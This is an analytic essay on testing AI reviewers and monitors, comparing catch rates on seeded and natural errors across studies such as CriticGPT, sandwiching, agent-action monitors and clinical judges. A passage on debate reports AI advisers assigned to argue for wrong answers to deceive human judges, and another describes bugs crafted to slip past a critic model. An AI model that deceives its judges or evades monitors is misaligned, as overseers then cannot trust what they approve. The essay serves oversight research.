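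A tester who uses a key to select errors also has to keep it from the reviewer. Yeadon and colleagues ran eight models as reviewers, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the average catch rate by about 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer, the catch rate fell by 8 points, which could be chance. The researchers then told seven of the reviewers that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. The share of faulty solutions they flagged was 66 points lower than with the true answer, and also lower than with no answer. A faulty key can therefore lead a tester to select the wrong cases and also mislead a reviewer who sees it. Yeadon and colleagues found defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

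Even without the key, a reviewer can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore checked whether the reviewer gave the right verdict on each solution and, for flawed solutions, whether it named the error that experts had identified. On a set of science questions with seeded flaws, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on the verdict but clearly worse at naming the error. A doctor who did the same task on the medical questions, where the errors were the model's own, rejected 44% of the flawed solutions but named the expected error in only 34% of a slightly smaller set.

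Recchia and colleagues also gave people arguments written by GPT-4 about whether a computer program worked. People's explanations of what was wrong matched the experts' 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Some of the difference may come from experts disagreeing about what the flaw was. But if flaws are harder to find when the conclusion is right, a test that filters by final answer leaves out the hard cases and overstates how well a reviewer checks reasoning.

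### Errors that people have already reported

Corrections and retractions of scientific papers identify natural errors without an answer key. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used them to build SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers. They started with preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published papers. A first automated pass left about 27,000 reports that pointed to a specific place in a paper. The researchers then required that the paper date from 2024 or later, that a reader could identify the error from the paper alone, and that the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Of the errors in the benchmark, 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

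These errors occurred naturally, but each one entered the benchmark only after someone noticed it and the authors admitted it. The benchmark therefore excludes errors that everyone has missed, although an AI reviewer may be most useful for finding those. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's test of CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, on bugs that people had already found.

This can make a reviewer look better than it is. Suppose that half of the 50 wrong decisions in the earlier example are easy to notice and half are hard, and that people report 50% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. A reviewer that catches 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones would catch 60% of all the errors but about 85% of the reported ones.

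The bias can also go the other way, because people and models notice different things. Duplicated images were so common among the candidates for SPOT that Son and colleagues removed some to keep them from dominating the set. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found none of the 27 that remained but found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images and fewer than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. The two models' ranking on SPOT therefore depends partly on what readers tend to report and on how many of those reports the researchers kept.

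A list of reported errors may also be incomplete. Of the ten models tested, all from early 2025 or before, o3 did best overall. In a single attempt it caught 21.1% of the listed errors, with a precision of 6.1%, counting every flag not on the list as a false alarm. When experts examined some of these flags in case studies, they found only one that was probably correct, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Son and colleagues conclude that models are very unlikely to flag real errors outside the list.

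That may hold for the models they tested, but probably not for better ones. Xi and colleagues point out that many withdrawn preprints never went through peer review and may contain errors besides the stated reason for withdrawal. Bianchi and colleagues found errors in published papers too. A reviewer that correctly reports more of these unlisted errors would get a lower precision score from SPOT.

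SPOT also tests a narrower task than reviewing a paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that SPOT and a similar benchmark of withdrawn papers used a prompt designed to extract errors. A model given such a prompt may find more errors than a complete review system would report.

### Disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement therefore reveals errors without a key or any human reports, but it doesn't show which model erred. Suppose the system under review and a second model each get 5% of the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of each other. They disagree on 95 questions, and the system is wrong on half of these. If the second model is instead wrong on 20%, they disagree on 230 questions, and the system is wrong on only 40 of them, or 17%. Filtering for disagreement also misses every question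 that both get wrong, and there will be more of these if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Filtering for disagreement between models selects hard questions, which a model can still answer correctly. In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, for at least 50 of the 130 sound solutions, another model answered the same question incorrectly. A disagreement filter would have selected those sound solutions along with the real errors.

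People can also disagree on hard questions. Guo examined 50,000 questions about images, each with answers from ten people. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer. Among the questions that all six tested models failed, the share was 66%. When people disagree this way, the models' disagreement with each other or with the official answer is not good evidence of an error.

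### Why a filtered set needs right decisions

Like the psychology benchmark, a filtered set that contains only errors cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because it has no right decisions for the reviewer to flag. Every flag falls on a wrong decision, so precision is 100% by construction.

A test that uses only faulty solutions can rank the worst reviewer first, because it doesn't measure false alarms. Among the eight reviewers that Yeadon and colleagues tested without giving them the answer, DeepSeek's V4 Flash caught the most faulty solutions, 97%, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged only 4% of the sound solutions, but such a test would have ranked it well below V4 Flash because it caught 73% of the faulty ones.

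Retracted papers would produce the same problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Both models would seem to be excellent reviewers if they were tested only on retracted papers. Some of the ordinary articles no doubt contained errors, but a model that gives almost every article the same verdict does not help an editor decide which to check.

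The tester can fix this by adding right decisions from the same run. A faulty key does much less harm among these than among the errors. In the yes-or-no version of the earlier calculation, 923 decisions match the key, and only 1.5 of them are wrong, because a wrong decision matches only when the key is wrong too. The key's other 28.5 mistakes are all among the 77 mismatches, so a tester who can recheck only some of the labels should start there. If the reviewer judges reasoning, the matches need checking as well. In the test by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 154 solutions with a right answer contained an error.

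Recchia and colleagues included 64 medical questions that the model had answered correctly alongside the 255 it had answered wrongly. They chose this ratio so that the model would score 20%, the same as random guessing among five options. The correct answers make it possible to measure a false-alarm rate, although the researchers set the 80% error rate themselves.

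## Running the protocol without seeding

In an unseeded run, the tester plants no errors and selects no cases, and the reviewer checks every decision. The example of 1,000 decisions was an unseeded run, so its 50 wrong decisions make up the whole natural error stratum.

### What the tester gains

An unseeded run contains the kinds of errors the system really makes, which can differ from those a tester would think to plant. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied monitors, models that review an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. In one of their two test environments, the agent handles orders, exchanges and returns for an online shop. Of the 200 errors they seeded there, 40 affected something that belonged to a different customer, such as another person's order. They also examined 113 actions in which the agent had departed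 from the correct plan by itself, and none of these affected another customer. The agent got a detail of a requested action wrong in 55 of them, and the other 58 were extra actions that nobody had requested.

A test without seeding also measures false alarms on the system's own correct decisions. When Han and colleagues' main monitor, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, reviewed one action at a time, it rejected 13 of 31 correct actions (42%) from the reference plans but only 9% of the 414 correct actions that the agent had drafted itself. A tester who used only reference plans would have greatly overestimated how often one-at-a-time review rejected the agent's correct actions. The gap was much smaller when the monitor reviewed two actions at a time, with rates of 19% for the reference plans and 22% for the agent's drafts.

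An apparent false alarm is a real one only if the gold answer is right. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) includes a case study of proofs that annotators had labelled correct and a model had rejected. When the model was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of these rejections pointed to critical errors that the annotators had missed.

Without seeding, the error rate is also the system's own, so the example's estimate that 2.3% of passed decisions are still wrong needs no adjustment. The 95% interval is 1.5% to 3.5%.

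### What the tester gives up

Without seeding, the tester can't control which errors occur, where they occur or how hard they are to find, and some experiments depend on that control. Lim and colleagues planted their errors because natural ones are hard to control across the six formats of reasoning they compared. Han and colleagues studied how a monitor's judgment changes with the number of actions it reviews at once. In ordinary records of an agent's work, longer reviews also tend to involve harder tasks and different errors, so a change in the catch rate could have several causes. They planted the same error at the end of windows of actions of different lengths so that only the length varied.

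Rare but dangerous errors may not turn up in an unseeded run. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six models as judges of AI agents that work with electronic health records. Her 416 seeded errors include medication doses ten times too high. Only three of the 300 tasks in the original benchmark call for a medication order, so she added 15 more. Even then, suitable agent runs were so scarce that 32 of the 34 correct medication records she altered came from a script. An unseeded run of the original benchmark would have shown almost nothing about overdoses, which are surely among the errors a hospital most wants to catch. A system may also make errors that don't appear in a small sample. None of the shop agent's 113 sampled mistakes affected another customer, but such errors could still make up to about 3% of its mistakes.

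The tester also gives up control over the number of errors. Ghafouri ran two agents on her tasks 1,260 times in total without altering anything. The benchmark's grader accepted 587 of these runs, and a stricter rule-based checker flagged nine of those, or 1.5%. That gives nine possible natural errors that got past the grader, compared with 416 seeded ones.

For some kinds of work, natural errors are difficult to collect. *Tricky²* (2026) describes a set of programs that contain both human bugs and bugs planted by language models. The paper says that natural model bugs would have been preferable because they are more realistic, but that collecting enough of them was infeasible because there are limited records of who or what wrote a piece of code and limited access to codebases.

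### How many errors a run needs

If a run contains *n* errors and the reviewer catches a share *p* of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate, a standard interval that works reasonably well for small samples, is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

With 50 errors and 30 caught, this gives the interval of 46% to 72% mentioned earlier. A better system that errs on only 1% of 1,000 decisions makes 10 errors. If the reviewer catches 6 of them, the interval runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to tell whether the reviewer catches most errors or misses most of them.

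To plan a run, a tester can use a simpler approximation. Knowing a catch rate *c* to within *d* on either side takes about

$$n = \frac{z^2\,c\,(1-c)}{d^2}$$

errors, and *n*/*e* decisions to produce them at an error rate of *e*. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92.

| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | 95% interval if 60% are caught | Decisions needed for 92 errors |
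|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 53% to 67% | 460 |
| 5% | 50 | 46% to 72% | about 1,850 |
| 1% | 10 | 31% to 83% | 9,200 |

The tester needs a gold answer to each of these questions, since any decision could be wrong. The doctors working for Recchia and colleagues typically took 29 minutes per question. At that rate, one doctor would need about 4,400 hours to answer 9,200 questions, which is more than two years of full-time work.

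The number of errors in a run varies by chance. A system with a true error rate of 1% makes between 4 and 16 errors in most runs of 1,000 decisions. At an error rate of 0.1%, more than a third of such runs contain no errors. A run without errors makes a system error rate above about 0.3% unlikely, but it gives no catch rate and so no evidence of how good the reviewer is.

An unseeded run of an accurate system can measure a reviewer's false alarm rate long before its catch rate, because the system makes many right decisions and few errors. In the original example, the reviewer flagged 95 of 950 right decisions, or 10%, and the interval around that rate is only 8% to 12%.

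Comparing two reviewers takes even more errors. A tester who gives the reviewers separate sets of decisions needs about 350 errors in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 60% and 70%. Giving both reviewers the same decisions usually reduces that number, because the tester can then look at the errors that only one of them catches.

These calculations also assume that the errors are independent, and natural errors often aren't. A system that misapplies one rule may get every question about it wrong, and a reviewer that misapplies the rule in the same way will miss all of those errors. The formula for repeated runs of the same case also applies to these groups. If the 50 errors come in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 17 independent errors. The interval around 60% widens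 to roughly 37% to 79%.

### Choosing tasks with many errors

One way to get enough errors is to choose a task that the system does badly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues did this in an early unseeded experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the people supervising it but less than the experts who judge the result at the end.

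The participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each of these. The researchers drew 100 questions at random for each task and condition. They planted no errors, so any false claims in the conversations were the assistant's own. They scored the answers with the answer keys that came with the questions instead of asking experts to judge them.

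On its own, the assistant answered 57.2% of the MMLU questions and 59.2% of the QuALITY questions correctly. At those rates, it would make about 40 errors in 100 questions, as many as a system with a 1% error rate would make in 4,000. People working alone scored 57.2% on MMLU and 48.6% on QuALITY. People working with the assistant scored 75.4% and 76.8%, above the best automatic method the researchers tried, which scored about 66% on each task.

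This is good evidence that the conversations helped, but we can't calculate a catch rate from the scores. Participants questioned the assistant freely and then chose an answer, instead of receiving a fixed decision to flag or pass. If right answers rose from 57 to 75, people could have corrected 18 errors and introduced none, or corrected 25 and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record the system's decision on each question before the review begins.

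The experiment was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn when to distrust the assistant. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, however, and participants still missed some of the assistant's errors. When the researchers combined four participants' answers and kept only those with the highest possible confidence, 19% of MMLU answers and 12% of QuALITY answers were wrong.

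*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a contrasting design, in which some advisers had to argue for a wrong answer. Those errors are seeded, because the researchers decided in advance which advisers would be wrong. Human advisers assigned a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. With AI advisers, the judges were more accurate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because the model lied so badly that the judges could tell it had been assigned a wrong answer, a clue they wouldn't have if an assistant made an honest mistake.

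### Natural errors from a shop agent

Han and colleagues' main result rests on seeded errors. In the online shop, when Llama 3.3 70B reviewed eight planned actions at a time instead of one, its catch rate rose from 76.5% to 97.0%. Its false-alarm rate on the reference plans also rose, from 41.9% to 93.5%, so at eight it was rejecting nearly everything. The researchers then looked for natural errors to see whether the catch rate would rise there too.

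The agent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, first drafted actions for the full set of tasks with its temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero. Keeping every draft that departed from the correct plan gave 31 errors that the monitor could judge both alone and in a window of three actions. The catch rate was 9.7 percentage points higher with three actions, a net gain of 3 errors, but the 95% interval runs from −3.2 to +25.8 points and so includes zero. The task set could not supply more errors, because running the agent again at temperature zero should produce much the same drafts.

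For a second collection, they raised the temperature to 0.7 and had the agent write three drafts from each starting point. This produced 99 errors for the comparison. The difference was 7.1 points, or 7 errors, with an interval from −1.0 to +15.2. The interval is narrower by a factor of 1.8, about as expected from tripling the number of errors, but it still includes zero. If the difference stayed at 7 points, it would take roughly 130 errors for the interval to exclude zero, and about 260 for an 80% chance of excluding it.

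Both collections point in the same direction as the seeded errors, which is mildly reassuring, but neither is strong evidence. Both stop at three actions, well short of the eight at which the monitor rejected nearly everything. Han and colleagues also note in their limitations that the natural errors match the rise in catches but not the peak they found at one or two actions in the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

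They report the two results side by side without pooling them. Only the first collection followed their preregistered plan. The higher temperature also changes how the agent works, so it may make different errors.

They also tried two outside sources of natural errors, and both failed. One was a benchmark in which people had labelled the steps of agents' work. Those agents had carried out each step before choosing the next, so a later step could use the result of an earlier one. But the monitor has to review a batch before any of it runs. If the first step looks up an order and the second refunds it, the monitor cannot check the refund until the lookup has happened. Between 83% and 100% of windows of three or more steps had this problem, so the test would mostly have measured how the monitor deals with missing information.

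The other source of natural errors was a weaker agent. Han and colleagues took its first natural error on a task and inserted it into their own windows of correct actions. The information needed to judge the error was available in all 43 cases when the monitor reviewed the error alone, but in only 1 of 18 when it reviewed a window of eight actions. They conclude that a natural-error test with enough cases needs errors that exist before anything runs. More generally, a natural error depends on what the system knew and had done when it made the mistake, and moving the error into another test can remove that context.

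### Whose errors count as natural

Even where another model can easily be given the same context, as with exam questions, a weaker model's natural errors may not resemble those of the system under review, and there is some evidence that they are easier to recognise. Borrowing them does reduce the number of questions needed. If the system under review errs on 1% of questions and the weaker one errs on 20%, the weaker system produces 92 errors in about 460 questions, while the system under review would need about 9,200.

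*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares seven models on five benchmarks by how well their justifications help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to rank among the lowest, while weaker ones such as OLMo 2 7B often ranked highest. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, for instance, raters did much worse on the wrong answers of two frontier models than on those of small ones, but about equally well on right answers that they accepted. The raters were language models, so the result is relevant to AI reviewers. Testing a reviewer on a weak model's mistakes may well overstate the share of a strong model's mistakes it would catch.

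The same caution applies to errors from existing collections. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tests whether models correct mistakes, takes one of its three test sets from mathematical solutions in which a language model made genuine errors. Those errors are natural for the model that wrote the solutions, but another model might never make them. Likewise, the human bugs in *Tricky²* are natural errors by programmers, and a reviewer's catch rate on them may not hold for code written by an AI agent.

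The error rate also depends on the stage at which the review takes place. Of Ghafouri's 1,260 unaltered runs, the benchmark's grader rejected 673. A reviewer that checked all the runs would face an error rate of about 53%, if the grader was right to reject those runs. A reviewer that checked only the accepted runs would face an error rate of about 1.5%, if the rule-based checker was right. Both sets of errors are natural, but the grader had already missed all the errors in the second set.

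A protocol can also change the questions themselves. In a debate between two models, for example, the debaters decide which points to put to a human judge. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask could be wrong on most of the questions in a debate if the debaters learn to ask unusual ones. The ordinary error rate would then be a poor guide to the judge's errors in the debate. To measure a protocol's errors, the tester has to run it with the system, settings and questions it will have in use. The tester also has to report all of these, because calling the errors "natural" means little otherwise.

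### Why the strata need separate counts

A tester with too few natural errors could also add seeded ones and report a single catch rate for both. Suppose the reviewer from the example catches 80 of 100 seeded errors and 30 of the 50 natural ones.

| Errors | Number | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Natural | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
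| Pooled | 150 | 110 | 73% | 66% to 80% |

The pooled rate of 73% describes a mixture of seeded and natural errors that exists only in the test, not either set alone. It looks more precise than the rate for natural errors because its interval is narrower, but that interval excludes 60%, the reviewer's rate on the system's own mistakes.

The tester also chooses the mix of seeded and natural errors, which affects the pooled rate even when the reviewer stays the same. With the same two catch rates, the pooled rate would be 78% if there were 400 seeded errors instead of 100, and 66% if there were 20.

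Pooling can rank a worse reviewer above a better one. Suppose a second reviewer catches 312 of 400 seeded errors (78%) and 28 of 50 natural ones (56%), and both rates are lower than the first reviewer's. Its pooled rate is still higher, at 76% (340 of 450) compared with 73%, because a larger share of the errors in its test were seeded, and those are easier to catch.

Some researchers already test planted and natural errors separately. *Self-Correction Bench* has separate sets for simple planted errors, planted reasoning errors and genuine model errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) defines errors written by a program and errors made by the model itself as two distributions, and tests correction on each. Even there, the natural errors are an incomplete sample, because the scoring checks only for kinds of error the researchers had modelled.

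A mixed test can still be useful if the tester records which errors are seeded and counts the two kinds separately. The seeded errors can cover rare dangers such as overdoses, and the natural ones can show how well the reviewer catches the system's ordinary mistakes. A tester who wants a single catch rate for ordinary use should report the natural one with its wide interval, unless there is separate evidence that the reviewer catches both kinds equally often.

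## Whether seeded errors stand in for natural ones

A tester who has too few natural errors may want to use the catch rate on seeded ones as an estimate for the system's own mistakes. Harlan Mills's method of estimating how many bugs remain in a program relies on the same substitution. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The seeded errors are of the same kinds as the natural ones, in roughly the same proportions.
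2. Within each kind, seeded and natural errors are equally hard to catch.
3. Both reach the reviewer in the same way, so their position or presentation doesn't make one easier to notice than the other.

If all three premises are true, the catch rate for seeded errors also applies to natural ones. If any premise is false, the seeded rate could be too high or too low, and the tester needs natural errors to find out which.

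### Whether the kinds match

An overall catch rate is an average over the kinds of error in the test:

$$c = \sum_k w_k\,c_k$$

Here *w*ₖ is the share of errors of kind *k*, and *c*ₖ is the reviewer's catch rate on that kind. Even if every *c*ₖ is the same for seeded and natural errors, the overall catch rate will usually differ when the shares do.

The mix of error types can vary a lot between systems. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three models solve 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and collected their wrong answers. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of those of a more accurate DeepSeek model. The rest were misreadings of the question or faulty logic. A reviewer that catches 90% of calculation errors and 40% of all others would catch 71% of errors planted in GPT-3.5's proportions, but only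 51% of errors in DeepSeek's proportions. The error proportions are rough, because each model classified its own errors and DeepSeek made only 30.

If seeded and natural errors differ only in the proportions of each kind, the tester can correct for the difference by measuring the catch rate on each kind of seeded error and weighting the results by that kind's share of natural errors. This takes fewer natural errors than measuring the catch rate on each kind of natural error directly, but somebody still has to find and classify those errors.

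A tester can at least check that the planned kinds of error occur naturally. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a judge for models' reasoning about security holes in software. No labels exist for the errors in such reasoning, so the researchers planted known errors in valid reasoning. Before doing so, they compared their error categories with failures in real model output. This check guards against testing for errors that no model makes, but it doesn't establish how common each kind is.

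Most of the faulty entries in the citation benchmark by Kim and colleagues are synthetic, made for instance by changing one field of a real reference. The researchers derived 11 of their 14 kinds of fault from documented incidents. They could not trace the other three to any incident, and these make up 18% to 20% of the faulty entries in the two public data sets. They also kept the kinds roughly balanced so that each had enough cases for a comparison, so the proportions do not match those of real fabricated citations. The proportions affect the overall catch rate because most models caught nearly all of the easiest faults but did much worse on titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

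The benchmark also contains 108 fabricated citations from published papers. Kim and colleagues analysed 72 of these in detail, and 79% fitted a single one of their categories. But the published fabrications usually had several defects at once, while the synthetic ones rarely did. A citation with a false title, the wrong authors and a dead link gives a checker three chances to notice something, so the synthetic entries may be harder to detect than published ones in the same category. Kim and colleagues list the reliance on synthetic entries as a limitation, note that the 108 published ones are unevenly spread over the kinds of fault, and provide another 169 citations fabricated by ChatGPT as a separate test.

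### The two sets of bugs for CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the difficulty of seeded and natural errors. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and its researchers expected raters to miss more errors as the model improved. They therefore trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to give raters critiques of code that ChatGPT had written.

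The researchers needed bugs with a known location and description, because raters found it hard to judge a critique when they didn't know what was wrong with the code. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, which the researchers called tampering. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. When raters had this description, they agreed more often about which critiques were better.

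The tampering was adversarial. Contractors could run a critic model on the edited code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but the request made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. The researchers also replaced the critic twice during data collection, so later contractors were trying to fool an early version of CriticGPT.

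To see whether the edits had left traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers did poorly, but accuracy improved steadily with size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they probably weren't relying only on the traces that classifier used.

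McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of code. In one, contractors had inserted the bugs. The other consisted of ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. They describe the bugs in the second set as more natural but typically easier for people to spot. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. A human reviewer's critique was more likely to cover every serious problem when a rater had already detected the bug.

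The assumption of equal difficulty therefore fails for these two sets, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT's natural bugs were easier than inserted ones in general. The natural set leaves out the bugs that raters overlooked, which are presumably the hardest.

Another experiment in the same work gives some evidence about overlooked errors. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had judged "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When a critique pointed to a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

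The difference may overstate how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate second rating without critiques. If CriticGPT tended to flag the worse answers, a second rater would have found more problems among them even without reading the critique. A plausible critique could also have persuaded some contractors that a harmless detail was a serious fault. Still, the result is good evidence that natural errors got past the first raters.

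CriticGPT's advantage over people was also smaller on natural bugs. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural ones. These figures measure preferences rather than catch rates, but both favor the models.

In a harder test with natural errors, McAleese and colleagues found that an early critic gave contractors no significant help. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to programming-contest problems, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, and asked the contractors to pick the one that passed. The problems had to be hard enough to challenge the contractors, and ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them, so the failing solutions probably contained mistakes that a model of similar ability could not recognise. The researchers call the difference between inserted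 bugs and natural model errors a key issue for their method.

### Planted errors in answers from a database

An audit from October 2026 found a much larger gap, in the opposite direction. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a system that turns a question into a database query in SQL and writes an answer from the result. A score determines whether the system shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that develops the system, but their results are mostly unfavourable to the score as originally designed.

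GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 questions from BIRD, a public set of database questions with reference queries. GPT-5.4 then compared each answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers dropped unclear cases, leaving 1,515 answers, of which 410 were wrong.

Venkat and Anjali seeded eight kinds of error. For each kind, they altered 60 answers that had been labelled correct. Where the error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new result, so that the text would agree with the data. Fixed rules could detect four of the kinds, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist or a number that appears nowhere in the result. For the other four, the score relied on a language model as judge. The researchers also recorded how each answer had scored before they altered it.

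| Planted error | Withheld after the change | Withheld before the change | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds detectable by rule | 100% | 35% to 40% | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong time window | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a sum for an average | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
| Changed intent | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Partial answer | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

The system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors that needed a judge. But it had already withheld at least a third of the same answers when they had no errors, mainly because the score penalised any unsupported remark, even in commentary around a correct result. The last column excludes those answers. Planted errors that needed a judge caused the system to withhold 70% to 91% of the rest.

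The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced on its own. It also withheld 35.7% of the right ones, so most of the 43.7% may have little to do with the errors. If the system withholds 35.7% of wrong answers for unrelated reasons too, the errors themselves lead it to withhold only 8.0 of the remaining 64.3 percentage points, or about 12%. This calculation is rough, but 12% is a fairer figure than 43.7% to compare with the 70% to 91% for planted errors.

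The labels are uncertain because a model made them. Venkat and Anjali had to rebuild their labelling program, and on the same answers the new version changed 114 labels from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, raising the share labelled correct from 72.9% to 82.6%. Two people checked ten answers from a later run and agreed with the model on all of them, but ten is too few to validate the labels. But mislabelled answers alone are unlikely to explain the gap. If all 114 were right, and the system withheld them as often as other right answers, its rate for the wrong answers would rise only to about 47%. The pattern also recurred when the researchers repeated the BIRD test and when they used a second benchmark, Spider. The system withheld 54% of the wrong answers and 47% of the right ones in the BIRD repeat, and 55% and 49% on Spider.

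The difference arises partly because there were few natural errors of the kinds these rules check for. The rules caught every invented table and bad join that the researchers planted, but GPT-5.1 rarely invents tables, and the BIRD databases are clean. The score is a weighted average, and removing the component that checks tables, joins and placeholder values made it no worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

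The natural errors may also have been harder for the score to detect. Part of the score measures agreement among five separately generated answers to the same question. If the model misreads the question in the same way all five times, the answers agree and this part of the score misses the error. A seeded error changes only the answer that the user would see, so the other four are unlikely to share it. Venkat and Anjali conclude that seeded errors overstate detection in real use, and that testers should report the detection rate for natural errors alongside the rate for seeded ones.

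The results for CriticGPT and for the database system are consistent, given how the errors were chosen. OpenAI's contractors designed bugs to get past a critic, whereas Venkat and Anjali planted errors that the score's checks were supposed to catch. A tester therefore can't just reduce a seeded catch rate by a standard amount to estimate the rate for natural errors, because the seeded rate may be too high or too low depending on how people chose the errors.

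### How the error reaches the reviewer

*Self-Correction Bench* keeps the error the same and changes only its position. In its simplest example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. One version puts this answer in the user's message. The other puts it at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. Here, the model corrects the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply.

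The benchmark measures the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A small Llama model with extra training on corrections reached the right answer in 36.3% of cases when the error was in its own reply and in 55.6% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot on that set of problems, meaning the relative drop in accuracy on its own errors, was therefore about 35%, compared with 97% before the extra training. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%.

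The 64.5% figure is a relative loss on errors that the models under test had not made, so it does not mean that models miss 64.5% of their own errors. The researcher, Ken Tsui, took the errors from elsewhere and put them into the models' replies because only then could he show each model the same error in both positions. He warns that the size of the blind spot is specific to this design and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

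He also tested the models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. The formula gives no useful number for these, since the rate of correction in the model's own reply is zero by definition. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models could therefore recognise at least that share of the mistakes, but had not done so in their own replies. The other errors may have been too difficult for them in either position.

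The blind spot matters most for a model that checks its own work as it goes. A separate reviewer receives every decision from outside, whether the error is seeded or natural, so a test can present both kinds in the same way. The blind spot may also be weaker in newer models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

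Even when seeded and natural errors are closely matched in kind, where they occur in the work can matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes an attempt to train three small models to notice and correct their own mistakes when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A program planted one to four errors in a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with a statement recognising the mistake and a corrected step.

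The researchers modelled the multiplication errors on mistakes that trained models had made, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check the match, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 possible wrong steps for each solution. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared exactly among the generated ones. Few seeded tests are likely to match natural errors this closely.

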